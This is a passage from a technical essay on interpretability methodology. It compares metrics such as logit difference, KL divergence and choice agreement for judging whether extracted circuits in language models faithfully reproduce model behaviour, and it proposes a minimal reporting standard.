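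Miller and colleagues argue that a score means little without the procedure that produced it, including the ablation and the prompts. This applies to every metric, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over another.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. They also ask researchers to report the number of prompts in each group, the size of the circuit and the ablation rule. They warn that the gap between the two rates can shrink because the circuit has become worse on the prompts the model gets right.

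These recommendations suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Logit difference suits claims about how the model chooses between two answers, KL divergence suits claims that the circuit reproduces the model's whole prediction, and agreement suits claims about individual choices.

### Do metrics agree about a finished circuit?

Heimersheim and Nanda expect metrics to agree at this stage, and the metrics do agree for very good and very bad circuits. Many published circuits fall in between, reproducing most but not all of the behaviour. For these circuits the metrics can conflict, as they did for the docstring circuits under mean ablation.

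That case also counts against using logit difference to settle every conflict, because the circuit with the lowest logit difference gave the model's answer most often. Logit difference helps in searching for a circuit because it picks up components that each contribute a little, but it may not be the best measure of whether the finished circuit reproduces the model's choices.

Before explaining a disagreement between metrics, researchers should check that it isn't noise. A result that passes a threshold on one metric and fails on another doesn't establish that the metrics disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides an example with two ablation methods instead of two metrics. It tested whether circuits extracted from words of a certain frequency work better on those words. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410m, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points when ablated activations were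 replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, which was statistically significant, and 0.2 points when they were replaced with zeros, which wasn't. However, the difference between the two results was not significant (p = 0.22).

The same check works for metrics. A researcher can resample the prompts many times, recompute both scores each time, and count how often the metrics still disagree.

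### High logit difference with high KL

A circuit with this pattern has the right preference between two answers but a different distribution over the vocabulary. It may no longer predict that a name comes next, or it may give unrelated words different probabilities. If only the average logit difference matches, it may also have the wrong preference on many individual prompts.

Splitting the KL into three parts separates these explanations. For the IOI task, the chain rule for KL gives

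KL(P‖Q) = KL(one of the two names, or another token) + P(names) · KL(which name) + P(others) · KL(which other token)

The first term treats each distribution as having only two outcomes. The other two terms rescale the probabilities within each group so that they add up to 1. The middle term is zero for any prompt where the logit difference matches.

Two circuits from the section on individual metrics had a perfect logit difference but a nonzero KL, for different reasons. Circuit 1 in the four-token example had a KL of 1.37, all from the first term, because it no longer predicts a name. The circuit that moved probability from "her" to "the" had a KL of 0.26, all from the last term.

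A large middle term despite a good average logit difference means that the circuit's preference between the names is wrong on individual prompts.

### High accuracy with low logit difference

Here the circuit may contain a weakened version of the model's mechanism, or it may favour the right answer without capturing what makes the model more or less confident.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 2 on another. One circuit has logit differences of 1 and 0.5, and another has 0.75 on both. Each recovers 25% of the mean logit difference and answers both prompts correctly, but only the first reflects the model's stronger preference on the first prompt. Plotting each circuit's logit difference against the model's for many prompts would distinguish the two circuits. The first circuit's points would lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.25, and the second's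 on a horizontal line.

A circuit could also favour a certain name for reasons unrelated to the task. To test this, researchers can run it on corrupted prompts for which the other name is correct. *Beyond Patching* expects a working circuit to have a positive logit difference (clean answer minus corrupted answer) on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. It measures signal strength as the difference between these two values. Reporting both values is safer, because a circuit with values of 3 and 1 has the same difference as a circuit with values of 1 and −1, but only the second changes its answer.

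### Good averages with bad worst cases

Extreme percentages can come from small denominators or from large errors that cancel in the average. The unnormalised gap on each prompt distinguishes these causes. If some prompts are still extreme in raw units, they may share a feature, such as a template, the order of the names or an object.

Some prompts will look bad by chance in any large sample, so a suspected cause needs testing on new prompts that differ only in that feature. For the IOI circuit, researchers could use pairs of sentences that are identical except that one mentions a kiss and the other a snack. A consistently larger gap in one version would show that the object matters.

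### High loss recovered with high KL

The increase in loss, in nats, is the first thing to check. If it is large, the high percentage probably reflects a very poor baseline. If it is close to zero, the circuit makes different predictions from the model but predicts the text about equally well overall.

Those different predictions may be noise from the replacement activations, or the circuit may consistently predict something else, as in the example with "tea" and "coffee". To tell which, researchers can run the circuit on the same prompt with activations from many different replacement prompts, average its output probabilities, and recompute the KL. Averaging tends to remove noise but not a consistent error. The KL of the averaged output is never higher than the average of the separate KLs and is usually somewhat lower, so only a large fall supports the noise explanation.

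### A current example of reporting several metrics

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports four measures for each of its 75 circuits on a copying task: KL divergence from the full model, accuracy, accuracy after removing the circuit, and the share of edges kept. The table shows some of the values the researchers used to choose a circuit size for each model.

| Model | Edges kept | KL (nats) | Circuit's accuracy | Share of the model's accuracy |
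|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32.9% | 0.238 | 52.9% | 85.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 0.284 | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 0.285 | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.4% | 0.485 | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.6% | 0.499 | 92.4% | 94.1% |

The circuit in the smallest model looks best by KL and worst by accuracy retained, probably because that model assigns its answers a smaller probability margin over the alternatives. Reversing a small margin adds far less KL than reversing a large one, so KL is a poor way to compare circuits from different models.

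The researchers used both KL and accuracy to choose the circuit sizes. They tried 11 ACDC thresholds per model and kept the circuits for which no alternative was both smaller and lower in KL. Of these, they mostly considered circuits with a KL below 0.5 and at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and a person made the final choice. They then tested the chosen circuits on prompts that hadn't been used to select them. Because ACDC also used KL in its search, the accuracy figures are the more independent evidence.

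The paper also shows how much accuracy can depend on which edges are kept. When the researchers left intact only the edges shared by the circuits for every word-frequency group, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised accuracy by between 0.22 and 0.85.

None of the four measures tests whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model on each prompt. This matters little for the larger models, which are right at least 92.9% of the time. But Pythia-70M is right on only 30–67% of prompts, depending on word frequency, so a circuit could match its accuracy closely and still give different answers on many prompts.

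Every circuit beat 100 random sets of the same number of edges. The researchers drew these edges uniformly from the whole model, without requiring them to connect. When a circuit keeps 2.6% of the edges, a random set of that size has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of containing all the edges of a given three-edge path. Most of the random sets therefore have few intact routes from input to output, so beating them is a fairly easy test.

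### Can a formal test replace a judgment about the score?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a harder comparison. They build each random circuit by adding paths from the input to the output until it reaches the required size. Their sufficiency test is whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits, at a 5% significance level. With the 100 random circuits they used, it must be more faithful than at least 96.

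Larger random circuits make the test harder. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. For the docstring circuit and the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, the figure was 30%.

Shi and colleagues also propose three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score on a prompt. The tests allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
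- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
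|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits fell substantially short of minimality. Removing about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, or a fifth from the IOI circuit, left faithfulness almost unchanged.

These tests replace an informal judgment with a stated threshold, but they still depend on an effect metric. Shi and colleagues used logit difference for IOI and docstring, log-probability for induction, and probability difference for greater-than, so the rows differ in metric as well as circuit.

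The equivalence test also ignores the size of each error, because it counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. An advantage of counting wins is that saturation doesn't matter when only two answers are plausible, because logit difference and probability then give the same result.

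A circuit can also pass the equivalence test because too few prompts were used. The test assumes that the circuit and model are equivalent unless there is enough evidence against it. Scoring lower than the model on 14 of 20 prompts is not enough to reject equivalence, but scoring lower on 140 of 200 is, even though both are 70%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

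They also compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random edges. For IOI and greater-than, ablating the whole model with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, but this didn't happen when they ablated with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. A formal test is therefore useful alongside the raw scores, but it is a poor replacement for them.

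### A minimal report

No published standard specifies which scores to report together. The recommendations and failures above suggest a short list:

- one task metric in raw units, for both the circuit and the full model;
- one metric for the whole distribution, usually KL from the full model to the circuit;
- agreement with the model's choices, separately for prompts that it gets right and wrong;
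- the baselines, including the fully ablated model's value on each metric;
- the order of averaging and dividing, if the report gives a percentage;
- the spread of the unnormalised gap over prompts;
- the same scores for random circuits of equal size.

A report of these numbers also has to state the prompts, the ablation, the size of the circuit, and whether the test keeps individual edges or whole components. If the search used KL, the numerical precision is also worth stating because of the rounding errors that Yang and colleagues found.

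A hypothetical IOI circuit contains 400 of a model's 10,000 edges. Researchers ablate all the other edges by replacing their values with values from corrupted prompts, then test the circuit on 1,000 new prompts. The model picks the right name on 950 of them and the wrong name on 50.

| | Full model | Circuit | Fully ablated model | 100 random circuits: median (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 (0.9) |
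| Mean KL from full model (nats) | 0 | 0.35 | 1.90 | 1.85 (1.50) |
| Same choice, model right | 100% | 98% | 54% | 54% (63%) |
| Same choice, model wrong | 100% | 28% | 48% | 48% (60%) |

The circuit's mean logit difference is 87.5% of the full model's, or 86.7% when both are measured relative to the fully ablated model's. On the middle 90% of prompts, the circuit's logit difference ranges from 2.1 below the model's to 1.3 above it. The mean absolute gap per prompt is 0.9 logits, but the two means differ by only 0.4 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

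A reader who saw only the 87.5% would learn that the circuit does the task nearly as well as the model. The table also shows that the circuit is far better than random circuits of the same size, and that it usually picks the right name when the model picks the wrong one. The circuit agrees with the model on 931 of the 950 prompts the model answers correctly, and it picks the right name on 36 of the 50 the model gets wrong. Its total of 967 correct answers makes it more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain.

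A random circuit that guessed between the two names would reproduce about half of the model's errors. The circuit under test reproduces 28% of the 50 errors (95% confidence interval about 17% to 42%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The circuit favours the right name on prompts where something else in the model overrides that preference.

### Objections to reporting several metrics

Reporting more metrics gives researchers more chances to find one that makes their circuit look good. If five independent metrics each had a 5% chance of passing a bad circuit, at least one would pass it 23% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

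Reporting a single metric doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a researcher can compute five and publish the best one. This is a good reason to name a primary metric, along with the threshold and baseline, before the final test. The claim about the circuit should determine the choice. Researchers would then report the other metrics whatever they showed, but couldn't make one of them the main result afterwards. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend specifying circuit size before the final evaluation.

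The risk also depends on how researchers combine the results. If a circuit has to pass every metric, adding metrics makes it harder for a bad circuit to pass, but also makes a good one more likely to fail by chance.

Another objection is that correlated metrics add little. Wu et al. and Méloux et al. both found little difference between metrics, which supports this. Readers would rarely learn much from adding log-probability to a report that already gives probability.

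Two metrics can correlate across many circuits and still disagree about a particular one. The correlation can also come from differences between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* pooled five models and found a correlation of 0.96 between circuit size and the share of a circuit's edges common to all word-frequency groups. The average correlation within a model was 0.01. Neither quantity is an effect metric, but pooling could make two effect metrics look interchangeable in the same way.

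Heimersheim and Nanda say that agreement among metrics is stronger evidence than any one metric alone. This is true only to the extent that the metrics could have disagreed. Adding more metrics computed from the same outputs also can't reveal a problem with the ablation that produced those outputs.

A benchmark usually has to rank methods. It can rank them by a primary metric and publish the others beside it, so that readers can see whether the order depends on the choice of metric. A weighted average of several metrics would also give a single ranking, but the weights would be arbitrary and the average would hide disagreements between the metrics.

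Reporting metrics together can also show which methods no other method beats on every measure. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking about circuit size and recovered performance this way, and consider a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than one that recovers 90% with 10%. Neither circuit is better on both measures, so preferring the smaller one is a judgment about how much performance to give up for a simpler explanation.
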